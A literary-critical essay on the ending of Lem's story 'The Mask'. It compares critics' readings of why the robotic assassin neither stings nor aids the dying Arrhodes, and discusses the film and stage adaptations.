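
The assassin finds Arrhodes lying unconscious on the castle stairs, losing blood with every breath. Hayles describes the fight as already over when she arrives, so the only decision left to her is what to do about a dying man.

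She stands over him and imagines him opening his eyes and seeing all of her, upside down. She asks whether that would have been a wedding or a merciless parody of one (pp. 238–239 in Kandel). She doesn't know whether she wants him to wake. In Kandel's translation she is "bride and butcher", where the Polish has the plainer "bride and murderess" (p. 48).

Parker quotes the next passage from the Polish edition (p. 49). The narrator dares neither touch the dying man nor draw back, because she isn't sure of herself while he is alive. She sees clearly that she has to carry out the king's sentence even on a man in his death throes, so she can't take the risk until he has drawn his final breath.

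Arrhodes groans once more and stops breathing. The assassin, her mind at rest, lies down beside him and wraps him in her arms. A snowstorm lasts two days, and the sun comes up on the third. The snow covering them doesn't melt, presumably because neither body gives off any warmth.

It is unclear why she doesn't sting Arrhodes as he lies dying in front of her, since she believes the death sentence applies even to a dying man. She might be resisting her program, or the program might be holding back the sting until he wakes. The program also might not trigger the sting because the captor's blow is already killing him.

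Her remark about risk is ambiguous because she never names the risk. Parker thinks she is afraid that she could inadvertently sting him while trying to comfort him. But the remark follows directly from what she says about her duty, and a dutiful executioner might think it risky to walk away from a man who could still recover. The Polish, *nie mogłam ryzykować* ("I couldn't take risks"), is no clearer. Perhaps she means both, since fear of stinging him would explain why she doesn't touch him, and duty would explain why she doesn't leave.

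Critics pay more attention to the first of these than to the second. If she wanted only to protect Arrhodes from the sting, she could have left the castle or lain on her back, as she did for the physician, since the sting can't come forward in that position. Instead she stays upright until he is dead.

In Kandel's version the narrator stands "in a gesture of supplication". The pose suits a mantis, whose Polish name, *modliszka*, is related to the word for praying. But a real mantis holds its forelegs that way while waiting for prey, and it hunts mostly by keeping still. An onlooker on the stairs couldn't have told whether she was holding herself back or lying in wait.

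### Waiting for him to wake

If the king wanted Arrhodes to suffer, a sting would be wasted on an unconscious man. The builders apparently gave him three days at the start of the hunt to be afraid, and they might also have designed the narrator not to sting until he could see who was attacking him. Hayles believes the narrator would have killed Arrhodes if he had recovered.

This explanation doesn't easily account for how the wait ends. If she has to carry out the sentence before Arrhodes dies, the program can't let her wait indefinitely. Its rule would have to be something like "sting him when he wakes or at his last breath, whichever comes first", but she doesn't sting him at his last breath.

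However, no machine could follow the second half of that rule reliably, because nobody knows which breath is the last until no other follows. A program that kept allowing for one more breath could miss its chance even if the narrator did not resist.

### A task that others have finished

The king may have wanted only Arrhodes's death, in which case a stranger has achieved it for him. Hayles comes close to this view when she describes the narrator, after Arrhodes's death, as having "fulfilled her programming", although the narrator never used her sting. Such a death would even suit the king's promise to his mother, since Arrhodes at least chose to fight, whereas he never knowingly chose an assassin.

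The narrator believes her task isn't over while Arrhodes still breathes. She may be wrong, as she has been about much else. If she is, the program isn't pushing her to do anything, so her fear of herself on the stairs has no basis. She would then deserve credit for trying to resist, but she wouldn't have overcome anything.

### Three defences of doing nothing

Buck thinks the narrator escapes the trap by choosing inaction. She can learn about her program only by testing it, so if she doesn't act, she gets no result. Afterwards nobody can say whether the program called for her to kill by stinging or to give up at the last moment, or whether it had broken down. Buck adds that even the program's existence becomes doubtful. While running, the narrator had expected her tangled reasoning to stop when she reached her goal (Polish edition, p. 44). By avoiding the final duel with her program, she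 lets the reasoning go on.

This describes the reader's position at the end very well. Buck is less convincing when he presents the inaction as a choice. Someone who dares neither touch a man nor leave him sounds stuck, and in Kandel's translation she stands there "powerlessly". Buck also attributes her inaction to seeing that every course of action is hopeless, whereas she says she isn't sure of herself. Her uncertainty would be a reason to keep still only if she still cared whether Arrhodes died by her sting.

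Buck also credits her inaction with too much when he claims that it releases unpredictable forces of life that don't fit within any program. Arrhodes already has his fatal wound when she stands over him, so her inaction didn't cause it. Buck believes that a tragic ending is no longer possible once she has refused to act, and that she leaves the story like a living person with a boundless space in front of her, which is hard to accept when Arrhodes is dead in her arms.

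Parker reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. She argues that since even rebellion may help the king, the narrator has a chance of escaping her program only if she rejects every kind of action. Parker calls this a "non-gesture", a form of silence, and suggests that it may be the most feminine thing the narrator does, because silence is a way to refuse a language that denies her existence but that she has to use whenever she speaks.

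Parker refers here to an essay by the American critic Susan Gubar on Isak Dinesen's tale "The Blank Page". In the tale, a convent displays framed pieces of the sheets from royal wedding nights, and the one that visitors study longest is blank. Parker doesn't make the comparison, but Lem's story also ends with a marriage bed under a white sheet that doesn't reveal what would have happened.

If the builders could foresee a rebellion, though, they could also foresee a refusal. Parker suspects that even the iron filings were part of the program, so she has no good reason to assume that standing still wasn't. The refusal also does the king no harm, because Arrhodes, the man he hates, bleeds to death while the assassin looks on. It may have harmed Arrhodes. Perhaps nobody could have stopped the bleeding, but the narrator was the only one there to try, and she couldn't try without touching him.

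Parker also defends the ending as Lem's refusal to take sides. Parker argues that readers would have despaired of resisting anything if the narrator had stung Arrhodes. If she had saved him, they might have believed that people can escape their programming, which would have made them vulnerable to anyone who falsely promises freedom. Parker regards both beliefs as myths and thinks Lem leaves readers free to consider the two possibilities for themselves.

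This explains why a rescue might have felt unearned. But Parker treats the fate of one machine as a lesson about everyone. Lem could have had this narrator succeed or fail without implying that resistance always ends the same way.

Hayles credits the narrator with less agency. She thinks the machine can't refuse to kill Arrhodes and can only delay the sting while she waits to see whether he will recover. If the program is pressing her to act, holding back for as long as Arrhodes takes to die is an achievement, since at the ball she couldn't hold back a blush.

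But the delay can help Arrhodes only if he dies before it ends, so the narrator's mercy amounts to letting another wound kill him. Hayles writes that the narrator knows her programming will make her kill him if he recovers, but the narrator says only that she isn't sure of herself.

The narrator's restraint is hard to judge because it might have failed if the situation had lasted longer. Unless she managed to override her design, the scene rules out a simple mechanism that stings Arrhodes as soon as he is within reach. It doesn't show what would have happened if he had opened his eyes.

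### After his last breath

The narrator won't touch Arrhodes while he is alive, but she takes him in her arms once he is dead and she can no longer harm him. This is what one would expect if she had held back for fear of stinging him. If she had only been waiting to kill him as programmed, she would have had no reason to embrace him, and finishing the task wouldn't explain why she stays with him through two days of snow.

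The embrace is only partly tender. While hunting Arrhodes, she felt that he owed her his death, and she may be holding him as a hunter holds on to her catch. Parker calls it a grotesque version of marriage, in which the difference between the man and the machine disappears. Hayles is kinder, and thinks the narrator's compassion gives Arrhodes back respect and possibly love, although it can't save him. The love she felt as a woman had ended soon after the mirror scene, so if she loves him now, the feeling is either new or has returned even though it is of no use to the king.

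Hayles connects the third day with the Gospels, where it is the day Jesus rose from the tomb, and with the story's other threes, including the three days of courtship and the three days before the hunt. She also counts three births for the narrator: on the assembly line, at the entry into language and gender, and in front of the mirror. She wonders whether the sunrise hints at a fourth, after which the narrator might at last be her own person. Hayles doesn't expect the narrator to be an independent human being but thinks she might count as a nonhuman one, and offers her the monk's greeting in the plural: "You are our sister."

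The sunrise at the end is weak evidence of a rebirth. Arrhodes stays dead, though one rumour said he could revive the dead. But the narrator must have got up at some point, because she is telling the story, and the mechanical dogs she expected the king to send haven't destroyed her. Lem ends the story before she has to decide what to do without a target.

### How the readings fit the scene

| Reading | What one would expect on the stairs | How well it fits |
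|---|---|---|
| The program is in control, and the king wants a cruel execution | She waits for Arrhodes to wake, and stings him before he dies if he doesn't | Partly. She waits, but never stings him |
| The program is in control, and the king wants only a death | She does nothing once he is certain to die | Well while he is alive, but it doesn't explain her belief that the sentence still applies, or the embrace |
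| She has become free | She helps him, or at least makes sure that she can't hurt him | Partly. She doesn't sting him, but she stays armed and upright beside him |
| Mind and program share control | Each blocks the other, and she can neither help nor kill | Well. It explains why she neither touches him nor leaves |
| The program stands for social power | Even when she refuses to kill, she falls back on a part that her culture has taught her | Fairly well. She sees herself as a bride and lies down in a marriage bed |

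One could reply that the narrator may be free and still carry something dangerous. Someone with an infectious disease might refuse to touch a weak patient, and that wouldn't mean she lacked free will. This explains why the narrator keeps her distance from Arrhodes, but a person afraid of infecting a patient would normally leave the room, and the narrator stays with him.

The reading in which the narrator's mind and her program share control fits the scene best, but partly because it would have fitted many other scenes too. If she had stung Arrhodes at the last moment, critics could have said that the program had finally outweighed her mind. If she had tried to bandage him and stung him by accident, the reading would have fitted even better. The scene therefore supports shared control less than the table suggests. Her defiance adds little support to the idea of a foreseen rebellion for much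 the same reason.

### The story on film

In "Maska", the Brothers Quay's 2010 film of the story, the robot is beautiful both as a woman and as a machine, while the human world around her looks rotten. This makes her more sympathetic than in Lem's story, where she expects every human community to find her metal form repulsive. Viewers who admire her are more likely to see her stillness beside a dying man as mercy.

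Puppet animation also suits the suspicion that she never escapes, because the animators move the puppet between frames and so decide its every gesture and pause. The technique preserves some of Lem's uncertainty too. A picture of a motionless puppet can't show whether the character is refusing to strike or waiting to, and even her own words in the story don't settle the question.

The Polish actress and director Hanka Brulińska made "Maska", a 13-minute monodrama (a play for a single performer), in 2020 for the 2021 centenary of Lem's birth. This form is closer to the story than the Quays' puppets are, because the audience depends on the narrator's own account, as Lem's readers do. It is also harder to keep neutral. On the page, the narrator can say she wasn't sure of herself without any tone of voice, but an actress has to choose a tone, and sounding frightened or tender already suggests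 an answer.
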